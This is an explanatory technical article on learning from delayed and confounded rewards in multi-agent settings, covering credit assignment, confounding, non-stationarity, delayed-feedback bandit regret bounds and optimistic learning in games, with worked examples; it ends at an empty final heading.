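# Delayed and Confounded Feedback in Multi-Agent Learning

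## The problem and a worked example

Delayed and confounded feedback is a problem in machine learning that arises when an agent learns from rewards that come late and also depend on what other agents do. In this literature, an agent is any decision-maker that acts and receives rewards, such as a program that chooses adverts or a player in a board game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error, without being told which action was right. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards.

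Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each past action contributed to a reward. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate it with chess. The player gets +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and gets nothing before the game ends. Earlier moves contribute to a win along with the final one, but a single win is weak evidence about whether any particular earlier move helped. A simple shortcut is to spread the final reward over every step. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), the learner then reinforces useless actions that happened to occur in a success and suppresses useful ones that happened to occur in a failure. These errors tend to average out, though this may take a very large number of games.

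When several agents act together, the learner also has to determine which agent's action earned the reward. In another example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents gather resources on a grid and share one reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it. At the same moment, agent B picks one up elsewhere and the shared reward rises by 1, so agent A learns to associate walking away with reward.

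Teams of language-model agents face both delayed and confounded feedback. Runs of Kimi's Agent Swarm, in which one model assigns work to others, reach up to 1,500 coordinated steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Dividing a single final reward among that many decisions gives each one a weak and noisy signal. If the reward is divided equally, a message that decided the outcome gets no more credit than a routine one.

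### Two kinds of lateness

Sometimes an action takes effect immediately, but the agent learns the result late. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) gives the standard formal version, in which an agent facing a delay of $d$ rounds chooses its action for round $t+1$ knowing only the rewards from rounds up to $t-d$. If each late reward is labeled with the round of the action that earned it, the agent mostly has to wait. Without labels, the agent must work out which action earned which reward, and the delay becomes a credit assignment problem, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

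In online advertising, people often click on an advert days or weeks before they buy, so a recent click that will lead to a sale looks the same as one that never will. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) expresses the share of clicks that have produced a sale after a short wait as the share that will produce one within the full window, multiplied by the fraction of those sales that have already come in. Two sales per hundred clicks on the first day may therefore mean two in the end, or eight if three quarters of the buyers are still to come, and early data alone cannot show which. The system learns the timing from a second data stream, which records sales as they arrive and matches each to its click. This stream also needs correcting, because a burst of clicks ten days ago will make ten-day delays more common among today's sales, whatever the usual delay is. In a live test on the advertising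 system of the video platform Kwai, the method raised conversions by about 2.1% and revenue by about 1.9%.

In the other kind of delay, the consequence itself takes several steps to unfold. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) distinguishes the two kinds by whether later decisions still influence the outcome. In its example, an agent must pick up a key to open a door later. The key is worth nothing if the agent never goes to the door, so a timestamp on the final reward would not show how much credit picking up the key deserves. When only the report is late, choices made during the wait don't affect the outcome, and the agent has to ignore them.

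Many learning methods use recency as a rule of thumb, giving most credit to the actions an agent took shortly before the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that such methods reinforce these actions even when a much earlier one was responsible.

### One record, two explanations

A small example brings these difficulties together. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Write $x_t$ for agent 1's choice in round $t$ and $y_t$ for agent 2's. Agent 1's reward is

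$$r_t = x_{t-2} - 2y_{t-1}.$$

When agent 1 chooses 1, it earns one point two rounds later. When agent 2 chooses 1, agent 1 loses two points one round later. Agent 1 does not know this formula and has to learn from the record, of which this is a stretch:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's choice, $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's choice, $y$ | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
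| Agent 1's reward, $r$ | | | -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 | 0 |

Agent 1 receives -1 two rounds after choosing 1 and 0 two rounds after choosing 0. Choosing 1 therefore seems to lower its reward by one point.

In case A, agent 2 copies agent 1's previous choice, so $y_t = x_{t-1}$. The reward's $y_{t-1}$ term therefore equals $x_{t-2}$, and the reward is $x_{t-2} - 2x_{t-2} = -x_{t-2}$, which matches the table.

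In case B, agent 2 ignores agent 1. Both agents watch a light. Agent 1 chooses 1 in each round when the light is on, and agent 2, which is slower, chooses 1 in the round after. Once again $y_{t-1}$ equals $x_{t-2}$ in every round, and the table is identical.

Now suppose agent 1 chooses by tossing a coin. In case A, agent 2 copies the coin tosses, so the reward is still $-x_{t-2}$ and choosing 1 lowers it by 1. In case B, agent 2 still follows the light. If the light is on half the time, agent 2's choices reduce agent 1's reward by 1 per round on average, whatever agent 1 does. The average reward is $1 - 1 = 0$ after a 1 and $0 - 1 = -1$ after a 0, so choosing 1 raises it by 1. Agent 1 should therefore choose 0 in case A and 1 in case B, but its original record supports both cases equally.

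Keeping a longer record or watching agent 2 closely would not help. Because the two choices always match, any formula $r_t = a\,x_{t-2} + b\,y_{t-1}$ with $a + b = -1$ fits the data perfectly. The true formula has $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, but $a = -1$ and $b = 0$ fits equally well. Recording the light would not help either, because agent 1 never chooses 0 when the light is on and so has nothing to compare. Agent 1 needs some variation in its choices that does not come from the light. If it tosses the coin in only one round out of ten and compares only those rounds, it still gets the right answer, but more slowly.

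### Reactions, confounding and noise

The direct effect of an action is what it changes if the other agents' choices stay fixed. In both cases this is +1, the coefficient of $x_{t-2}$ in the reward. The total effect also includes the other agents' reactions. For a choice in round $t$ it is

$$E[r_{t+2} \mid \text{do}(x_t = 1)] - E[r_{t+2} \mid \text{do}(x_t = 0)],$$

where $E$ stands for the average and "do" means that agent 1 sets its choice from outside, as with the coin, instead of letting it follow whatever it normally follows. Researchers on causality use this notation, and Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, apply it to several agents acting over time.

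In case A the total effect is -1, the sum of the direct +1 and -2 from agent 2's copying. There is no confounding, so the record gives the total effect correctly, and an agent that wants reward should act on it for as long as agent 2 keeps copying. In case B agent 2 does not react, so the total effect is +1. The misleading -2 in the record comes from the light, which influenced both agents' choices. This is confounding in the strict sense, which means mistaking something that merely coincided with one's action for an effect of it.

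Suppose instead that agent 2 tosses its own coin. Agent 1 now receives +1 or -1 after choosing 1, and 0 or -2 after choosing 0. Single rewards are hard to interpret, but the averages are 0 and -1, and their difference of +1 is correct without any intervention. The standard error of that difference is about 0.14 with a hundred rounds of each choice and about 0.014 with ten thousand. This is ordinary noise, and more rounds average it out, whereas in case B a million rounds would only make agent 1 more certain of the wrong answer.

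| Agent 2's behaviour | Difference in the record | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies agent 1 (case A) | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| Follows the shared light (case B) | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tosses its own coin | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Which effect matters depends on the question. An agent choosing its next action usually wants to know the total effect, but someone judging the action itself may want to separate out other agents' reactions. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider an AI system that suggests treatments for patients with sepsis and a clinician who may override it. A different suggestion might have led to a better outcome only because it would have prompted the clinician to do something else, in which case it would be odd to call it the better treatment.

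In a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, the same group (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) calculated such a split for a simulated treatment that failed. They estimated that the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability had the clinician overridden the AI at one particular step. They attributed 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition. The parts add up to the total in the two-agent example because the reward is a plain sum, but they need not in general. In one of the group's experiments, the effect through the agents and the effect with the agents' later actions held fixed did not sum to the total.

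Their method also assumes that the unobserved influences on different agents are independent of one another. A hidden light that steers both agents breaks this assumption, so the method suits case A but would go wrong in case B unless the recorded state included the light.

### Crediting the wrong round

Randomising removes the confounding, but agent 1 still has to credit each reward to the right choice. Suppose it tosses its coin and follows the recency rule, crediting $r_t$ to the choice just before it, $x_{t-1}$. That choice doesn't affect $r_t$, which depends on the toss one round earlier, $x_{t-2}$, and on agent 2. With the light on half the time, the average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ whether $x_{t-1}$ is 1 or 0. Agent 1 would conclude that its choices make no difference, although each one changes the reward two rounds later by a point.

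Without the coin, crediting the reward to the wrong round can show an effect that does not exist. If the light stays the same from one round to the next nine times out of ten, agent 1's successive choices mostly agree, and crediting the reward to $x_{t-1}$ gives a difference of -0.8, close enough to the recorded -1 to be mistaken for a real effect.

Reactions may also be slower than the direct effect. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1 after three rounds instead of one. The reward becomes $x_{t-2} - 2x_{t-4}$, so each choice of 1 adds one point after two rounds and subtracts two points after four. An agent that randomises its choices but checks only the reward two rounds later finds an effect of +1, so it keeps choosing 1 and loses a net point each time.

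This example shows how the two kinds of delay mix when other agents are present. Agent 1's own contribution is like a late report with no timestamp, since nothing agent 1 does in the meantime can change the point. The effect that comes through agent 2 takes several steps to occur and depends on agent 2 continuing to behave as it did.

### When the other agent changes

There is no reason to expect that it will, because agent 2 may be learning too. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1 for 500 rounds and then chooses 1 in every round, while agent 1 tosses its coin throughout. The effect of choosing 1 is -1 in the first half. In the second half it is +1, because agent 2's choice no longer depends on agent 1. If agent 1 pools all thousand rounds, its average reward is -1 after either choice, so it estimates an effect of 0, which was not the true effect at any time.

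The general name for this is non-stationarity: the same action in the same situation yields different results at different times. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, express it as

$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_k) \neq J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_{k+1}),$$

where $J^i$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect, $\pi^i$ is its own policy, and $\pi^{-i}_k$ stands for the policies of all the others after their $k$-th update. Agent $i$ has changed nothing and its prospects have changed anyway. Standard guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good policy no longer hold.

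Other agents therefore affect a learner's reward in three ways. First, their choices contribute to it directly, which is harmless if those choices are independent of the learner's but misleading if something influences both. Second, they react to what the learner did earlier. Third, they may change how they choose, as they will if they learn. Old data then becomes misleading, and the learner can respond by forgetting it or by modelling how the others behave. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) compares these and other strategies.

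### The formal setting

Most theory on the subject describes the situation as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The game is always in some state. In each round all agents act at the same time, and the state together with everybody's actions determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state:

$$r^i_t = r^i(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t).$$

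Here $s_t$ is the state in round $t$, $a^i_t$ is the action of agent $i$, and $N$ is the number of agents. The two-agent example fits this form if the state holds agent 1's last two choices and agent 2's last one. Every reward then depends only on the current state, because the state includes the past choices that affect it. This does not help an agent that does not know which past choices the state must include. In case B the state must also include the light's current value and its value one round earlier, because agent 2 acts on the older signal.

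A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. If $\pi^*$ is such a set, then for every agent $i$ and every other policy $\pi^i$ it might adopt,

$$J^i(\pi^*) \geq J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{*-i}).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper. Once the rock player learns this, it switches to scissors, and the players keep adapting to each other. This can stop only when both play each hand with probability one third, since neither can then do better by switching. An equilibrium is thus a point where agents pursuing their own reward have no reason to change strategy. The definition doesn't guarantee that they will reach one, or that the outcome will be good for any of them.

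To measure how well an agent learns along the way, researchers use regret. External regret is the reward the agent lost against the best fixed action, on the assumption that everybody else would have acted as they did. Over $T$ rounds, with $r_t(a)$ for the reward that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, it is

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

An agent does well by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. The standard definition assumes that the other agents' choices would stay the same, which is harmless when those agents do not react. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that the definition is no longer adequate when they do. In case A, it holds agent 2's choices fixed and so counts only the direct effect of each action. This makes 1 the better action in every round, although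 an agent that always chose 1 would receive -1 each time and one that always chose 0 would lose nothing. Policy regret is meant to correct this by counting the reactions as well.

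## What late feedback costs a single learner

Without other agents, the only remaining difficulty is that feedback arrives late. The standard model for this case is the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one of $K$ actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only the reward of the action it picked, so it has to split its rounds between trying actions it knows little about and repeating the one that looks best.

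Theorists usually assume that rewards are either random or adversarial. Random rewards are drawn independently around a fixed average for each action. Adversarial rewards can follow any pattern. An adversary chooses the reward for every action in every round before the learner starts, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst rewards it could choose. In both cases, theorists measure the learner's performance by external regret.

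Without delay, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ under either assumption. A rough argument for random rewards is that trying each action $T/K$ times estimates its average reward to within about $\sqrt{K/T}$. The learner may then settle on an action worse than the best by that margin, and over $T$ rounds its regret adds up to $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 316, ignoring constants and logarithms.

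### Adding and multiplying

Suppose that every reward now takes 100 rounds to arrive. A website must choose adverts for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked, so it makes some choices it would have avoided with the missing reports. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that such a delay adds to regret when rewards are random and multiplies it when they are adversarial.

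When rewards are random with fixed averages, an old report is as useful as a new one. Joulani and colleagues use this fact to run an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for immediate feedback, inside a simulation. The learner keeps a queue of reported rewards for each action. When the algorithm selects an action with a reward in its queue, the learner passes that reward to the algorithm, and no real round passes. If the queue is empty, the learner plays the action for real every round until a report on it arrives. The algorithm thus runs as if feedback were immediate. The learner makes at most $d$ surplus plays of each action, because no more than $d$ reports can be outstanding at once. The extra regret is therefore at most of order $Kd$, regardless of the number of rounds.

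Later work removed the factor $K$. In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) regard the standard random case as well understood, with delay adding about the average delay to the regret. In the example, the total is $316 + 100 = 416$. The delay term stays additive even if the delay depends on the reward, as when a large sale takes longer to verify than a click. Reward-dependent delays do more harm when the actions share features, so that feedback on one action also informs the learner's estimates of others. With $n$ features, the delay term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

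With adversarial rewards the learner cannot reorder reports in this way, because the reward in round 5 may not help predict the reward in round 105. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of a learner, extending a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich devised in 2002 for fixed delays. If the delay is 100 rounds, they use 101 copies, which take turns. Copy 1 plays in rounds 1, 102, 203 and so on, and its last report arrives before its next turn. If delays vary, the algorithm uses any copy that is not waiting for a report, and creates a new one when all are waiting.

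Each copy plays $T/(d+1)$ rounds without delay, so its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT/(d+1)}$. The regret of the whole is no more than the sum of the copies' regrets, because each copy competes against the best action for its own rounds, which is a harder standard than one action for all rounds. The total is

$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{KT}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)KT}.$$

Delay multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{d+1}$, which in the example gives about 3,180, ten times the figure without delay. Each copy has only 99 rounds in which to compare ten actions, and it learns nothing from the other hundred copies. Joulani and colleagues had no lower bound for bandits, so they could not tell whether a better method existed.

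### One learner that changes slowly

*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single learner can do better by updating whenever a report arrives. Its regret is then of order $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, and no learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. This is at most $\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{dT}$, so the delay no longer multiplies the regret from having many actions. Unlike in the random case, the delay term still grows with $T$.

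Their learner gives each action a probability and draws one at random. Since it sees only the result of the action it drew, it divides that result by that action's probability. An action with a one-in-ten chance that scores 0.5 counts as 5 when the learner draws it and as 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.5. The learner then gradually shifts its probabilities towards the actions with better estimates. Because of the delay, it always uses the probabilities it would otherwise have had 100 rounds earlier. This does little harm if they change slowly. With a small enough learning rate, no probability grows by more than a factor of $1 + 1/d$ per round, and hence by less than about 2.7 over a delay of $d$ rounds.

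Similar reasoning applies when the learner picks from a continuous range. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits regret into the part that would exist without delay and a part that measures how far the learner's choices drift while feedback is outstanding.

Even a tiny delay can greatly increase regret when a learner's reward predictions are unstable. In *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025) study learners that see some information before each choice, such as a visitor's browsing history, and use a separate routine to predict rewards. For any such learner, they construct a case in which the routine makes no errors with immediate feedback, but a one-round delay makes regret grow in proportion to $T$. Their positive results therefore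 assume that the predictions change little from round to round.

### Where the two terms come from

Delays are seldom all equal. If $D$ is the sum of all delays, the best possible regret for adversarial rewards is of order

$$\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D},$$

up to logarithms. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, reach it without knowing the delays or the number of rounds in advance. With a constant delay $D$ is $dT$, or a million in the example, and the total is $316 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}316$.

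The $\sqrt{KT}$ term comes from seeing only one action's reward per round, and it exists with or without delay. The $\sqrt{D}$ term would remain even if the learner saw every action's reward. Suppose the adversary divides the 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. For each block, it tosses a coin in advance to decide which of two actions gives reward 1 throughout and which gives 0. Without delay, the learner would find the better action in the first round of each block. With a delay of 100, all feedback on a block arrives after the block has ended, too late to use. The learner then collects about 5,000 whatever it does. The action that does better overall gives reward 1 in about 54 of the 100 blocks on average, so it collects about 5,400. The regret is about 400, or $0.4\sqrt{dT}$.

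Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm handles the two costs separately. In each round it picks the probabilities that would have done best on the estimated results so far, subject to a penalty for lopsided probabilities that stops it from committing too early. One part of the penalty suits the problem without delay, and the other suits the game of blocks. The strength of the second part depends on how many reports have been outstanding in each round so far, which the learner can count even though it cannot know how late a missing report will be. The proven guarantee, including constants, is $4\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{8D\log K}$, or about 5,550 in the example, so the orders of magnitude are better for comparing settings than for forecasting losses.

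A few very late reports can inflate $D$ out of proportion to their effect on regret. If 200 reports take nearly 10,000 rounds each and the rest arrive at once, $\sqrt{D}$ is about 1,400, although ignoring those 200 rounds would add at most 200 to the regret. Zimmert and Seldin therefore give a refined version, which stops counting a round towards the total once its report is later than a threshold that the algorithm adjusts as it runs. The algorithm still uses the report if it arrives.

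*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) extends the additive form from short lists of actions to continuous sets in which similar actions earn similar rewards, as similar prices might.

### Not knowing which kind of reward it is

A learner often cannot tell whether its rewards are random or adversarial, and the difference matters more the longer it runs. Over a million rounds, a delay of 100 still adds only about 100 to the regret if rewards are random, but it adds about $\sqrt{D}$, or 10,000, if they are adversarial. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a single algorithm whose regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in both cases.

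The algorithm begins as if rewards were random, playing all actions equally often and dropping any whose average reward is clearly worse. It still tries dropped actions occasionally, because an adversary could otherwise make one of them the best as soon as the learner stopped trying it. After each batch of trials of a dropped action, it halves the chance of trying that action again if the results show nothing unusual, and doubles the chance if the action seems to have improved. It also checks that its estimates stay within the range that random draws would produce, and that its regret is not implausibly large. If a check fails, or dropped actions seem to improve too often, it switches permanently to an algorithm for adversarial rewards.

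With a constant delay and only a few actions, the new algorithm's regret on random rewards is at most about $\sqrt{T} + d$, or 200 in the example. The best earlier attempt could have regret of about $\sqrt{dT}$, or 1,000, on some problems of this kind.

### Rewards without labels

These methods require the learner to know which action earned each reward. A company that advertises on radio, television and the web at once may see only its total sales, not which advertisement led to each sale. If every reward arrived in full exactly 100 rounds late, the learner could count back to find the action. When the delay varies or a reward arrives in instalments, the learner needs labels that link rewards to actions.

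Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2022), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, study the version with instalments. An action's reward is at most 1 in total, and the adversary spreads it as it likes over the round of the choice and the next $d$ rounds. The learner observes only the sum

$$o_t = r_t^{(0)}(a_t) + r_{t-1}^{(1)}(a_{t-1}) + \dots + r_{t-d}^{(d)}(a_{t-d}),$$

where $r_s^{(j)}(a)$ is what action $a$, chosen in round $s$, pays $j$ rounds later. Running copies does not help here, because the learner cannot tell which copy to update.

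The solution is to hold one action until the rewards of earlier actions have stopped arriving. With $d = 2$, the learner holds each action for at least five rounds. The first two observations may include instalments from the previous action, but rounds three to five reflect only the current one. In general, a block lasts at least $2d+1$ rounds and the learner uses the last $d+1$. It adds up these observations, divides by $2d+1$, and feeds the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm as a single reward. Dividing by $2d+1$ keeps the reward between 0 and 1, because only the $2d+1$ most recent choices can have contributed and each adds at most 1. The learner also randomises the length of the blocks, because an adversary that knew where they began could do most of its damage in the opening rounds, which the learner does not measure.

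The ordinary algorithm now plays about $T/(2d+1)$ rounds, each worth up to $2d+1$. Its regret is therefore of order $(2d+1)\sqrt{KT/(2d+1)}$, which simplifies to $\sqrt{dKT}$, or about 3,162 in the example. Each block of at least 201 rounds yields one measurement, so 10,000 rounds yield fewer than fifty measurements, or about five per action.

This bound has the same order as the one for running copies of the learner on labelled feedback, but without labels it cannot be improved by more than a logarithmic factor. The adversary can withhold all the reward from a block of $d+1$ rounds until the last round. A learner that tries several actions within the block then sees only their total, so it gets one measurement, just as it would from repeating a single action. According to *Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Bandit Feedback* (2023), all the work on this kind of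 feedback relies on repeating actions, which labelled delay does not require.

With random rewards, losing the labels can do much less harm. The algorithm in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) also holds each action for a long run of rounds and averages everything that arrives during the run. With an average delay of 50 rounds, about 50 rewards from the previous action arrive during the run and about 50 of the current action's rewards arrive after it ends, so most of the error cancels. If the two actions average 0.6 and 0.5, the error in the run's total is about $50 \times 0.1 = 5$. Over a run of 1,000 rounds, that puts the estimate off by 0.005.

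The cancellation improves as the learner drops inferior actions, because the remaining actions have similar average rewards. Between phases, the learner plays one of the remaining actions for a while and discards what it observes, so that rewards from dropped actions do not leak into the next phase. An adversary could defeat the scheme by making the rewards that leak out of a phase differ from those that leak into it.

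The regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + Kd$, where $d$ is the average delay, which matches what Joulani and colleagues achieved with labels. The learner must know the average delay or an upper limit on it. Pike-Burke and colleagues tested the method on two actions with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, over 250,000 rounds and 200 repetitions. For every kind of delay they tried, the ratio of its regret to the queue method's settled at a constant, though its constants were worse. One variant, which used the variance of the delay to set the length of its runs, did badly when that variance was large, and had only just dropped the worse action by the end of the experiment.

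| Rewards | Order of regret | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 316 | 3,162 |
| Random, labelled | $\sqrt{KT} + d$ | 416 | 3,262 |
| Random, unlabelled | $\sqrt{KT} + Kd$ | 1,316 | 4,162 |
| Adversarial, labelled | $\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$ | 1,316 | 13,162 |
| Adversarial, unlabelled | $\sqrt{dKT}$ | 3,162 | 31,623 |

All rows use ten actions and an average or maximum delay of 100. The two figures of 1,316 match by coincidence, as the last column shows. Pike-Burke and colleagues did not prove a lower bound for random rewards without labels, so that row may overstate the effect of the delay.

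### What changes when other agents react

The guarantees for random rewards hold only if the average rewards stay fixed. The queue method uses a reward from round 5 in place of one from round 500, which would be a mistake if another agent had changed its policy in between.

The adversarial guarantees allow any pattern of rewards, but only if the adversary fixes its list of rewards before the learner starts. They therefore cover another agent that follows its own plan regardless of the learner's choices, but generally not one that responds to them.

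A single learner can still handle some simple reactions from other agents. When agent 2 copies agent 1 after three rounds, as in the earlier example, each choice of 1 in effect gives agent 1 a reward of +1 after two rounds and -2 after four. If agent 1 held each choice for nine rounds and looked only at the last five, it would see -1 per round for choosing 1 and 0 per round for choosing 0. It would correctly learn to choose 0 without knowing that agent 2 existed.

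This works because agent 2's reactions to separate choices add up, end within a known time and never change. If agent 2 retaliated only after two 1s in a row, the rewards would no longer be a sum of separate contributions. If it retaliated forever after a single 1, no block would be long enough for the effect to end. *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) points out that policy regret can grow in proportion to $T$ against an adversary that can react to past choices, even with immediate feedback.

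## When every player learns from out-of-date feedback

A single learner whose feedback comes late loses some reward but usually still finds a good action. When several players learn at the same time, late feedback shows each player how its actions would have done against policies the others no longer use. In some games, this determines whether the players' policies ever converge.

Matching Pennies is the simplest such game. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, because the opponent can exploit any preference for one side.

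### Circling outwards and spiralling inwards

Player 1's lean towards heads, $p$, is its probability of heads minus its probability of tails. Player 2's lean, $q$, is defined the same way. Both range from -1 to 1 and are 0 at the equilibrium. On average, player 1 earns $q$ points from heads and $-q$ from tails, while player 2 earns $-p$ from heads and $p$ from tails.

Suppose both players find out after each round what heads and tails would have earned on average, and each shifts its lean towards the better side in proportion to the difference. With $s$ for the size of the step,

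$$p_{t+1} = p_t + s\,q_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t - s\,p_t.$$

Let $s = 0.1$ and start from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$. Player 1 earns the same from either side, so $p$ stays at 0.5. Player 2 does better with tails, so $q$ falls to -0.05. Tails is now slightly better for player 1 too, so $p$ drops to 0.495 while $q$ falls to -0.1. After 16 rounds, $p$ is close to 0 and $q$ is -0.54. Because $q$ is still negative, player 1 keeps moving towards tails, and player 2 starts to move back towards heads. The pair $(p, q)$ circles the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds.

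The circle also widens, because each step follows the tangent and so ends outside the circle. The squared distance from the equilibrium, $p^2 + q^2$, grows by a factor of exactly $1 + s^2$ per round. With $s = 0.1$, the distance itself grows by 37% per lap. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it.

Averaged over many laps, the two leans are close to 0, so the players' average play is near the equilibrium. In *Countering Feedback Delays in Multi-Agent Learning*, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2017) point out that this is less useful than it seems, because players earn their rewards from the actions they actually take.

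Optimistic learning corrects the overshoot by predicting the next reward, usually by assuming it will equal the last one. The learner adds the last reward to its running total a second time, then removes the extra copy a round later when the real reward arrives. Player 1's step becomes $s\,[q_t + (q_t - q_{t-1})]$, where the bracketed term estimates player 2's position in the next round. If both players do this, they spiral inwards, and with $s = 0.1$ the distance shrinks by 27% per lap.

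### What one round of delay does

*Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, by Yuma Fujimoto, Kenshi Abe and Kaito Ariu, adds a delay of $d$ rounds and lets the learner count its prediction $n$ times. A plain learner has $n = 0$ and an ordinary optimistic learner has $n = 1$. Player 1's rule is now

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + s\,\big[q_{t-d} + n\,(q_{t-d} - q_{t-d-1})\big],$$

and player 2's is its mirror image. For small steps, the distance from the equilibrium changes each round by a factor of about

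$$\exp\!\big((d - n + \tfrac{1}{2})\,s^2\big).$$

The delay pushes the players outwards, the prediction pulls them inwards, and stepping along the tangent adds the $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in $d - n + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The players therefore converge when this sum is negative.

| Delay $d$ | Weight $n$ | $d - n + \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Distance after one lap, $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (plain) | $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 37% larger |
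| 0 | 1 (optimistic) | $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 27% smaller |
| 1 | 0 (plain) | $+\tfrac{3}{2}$ | about 2.5 times as large |
| 1 | 1 (optimistic) | $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 37% larger |
| 1 | 2 (remedy, $n = d+1$) | $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 27% smaller |

A single round of delay thus removes the whole benefit of optimism. Smaller steps don't restore it, because $s$ doesn't affect the sign. The proof lets the leans take any value, even beyond 1, but simulations with actual probabilities show the same pattern. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes and a four-round delay, players with $n = 3$ or $n = 4$ drifted away from the equilibrium, while players with $n = 5$ or $n = 6$ reached it.

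The extra weight makes up for rewards the learner has not yet seen. With a delay of ten rounds, the learner chooses its next action without the last ten rewards in its running total, and without the reward it is about to earn. A weight of 11 fills these eleven gaps with copies of the newest reward it has seen. Put another way, if rewards change steadily, today's reward is about the last one seen plus $d$ times the latest change. Setting $n = d$ adds those $d$ changes, so the learner behaves like a plain learner without delay. Adding one more copy, so that $n = d + 1$, makes it optimistic.

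However, the copies are guesses. The copy in the oldest gap is one round out of date, and the copy for the coming round is eleven rounds out of date. The errors add up to $1 + 2 + \dots + 11 = 66$ rounds, or $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ in general. The guarantee requires steps 66 times smaller than without delay to keep the guesses accurate enough, and its regret bound is 66 times larger.

That bound concerns the sum of all players' external regrets. Without delay, the sum stays below a constant for optimistic learners but can grow like $\sqrt{T}$ for plain learners. With a delay of even one round, the sum for ordinary optimistic learners grows at least like $\sqrt{T}$ in Matching Pennies. With $n = d+1$, the sum is again bounded by a constant, of order $d^2$, in any game with finitely many players and actions. The players also converge to an equilibrium if the game splits into two-player zero-sum games.

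A single learner facing an adversary cannot avoid extra regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ from delay. Players who all use the weighted method do better in the long run because each one's opponents change their strategies slowly and predictably. Ignoring constants, their delay term of $d^2$ is smaller than $\sqrt{dT}$ only once $T$ exceeds $d^3$, which is a million rounds when the delay is 100 rounds.

In simulations of Matching Pennies over 100,000 rounds with a 10-round delay, total regret was large for every weight tried up to 9 and small for 11, 13 and 15. With a 30-round delay, even a weight of 35 did not keep regret small, because the steps were too large for guesses that far out of date.

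These results assume that every player has the same fixed delay and sees what every action would have earned. For delays that vary randomly up to some limit, the paper suggests choosing $n$ above the longest possible delay and always using the reward from $n - 1$ rounds before the latest round. This keeps the delay constant, but players must ignore more recent rewards that have already arrived.

### Looking further ahead

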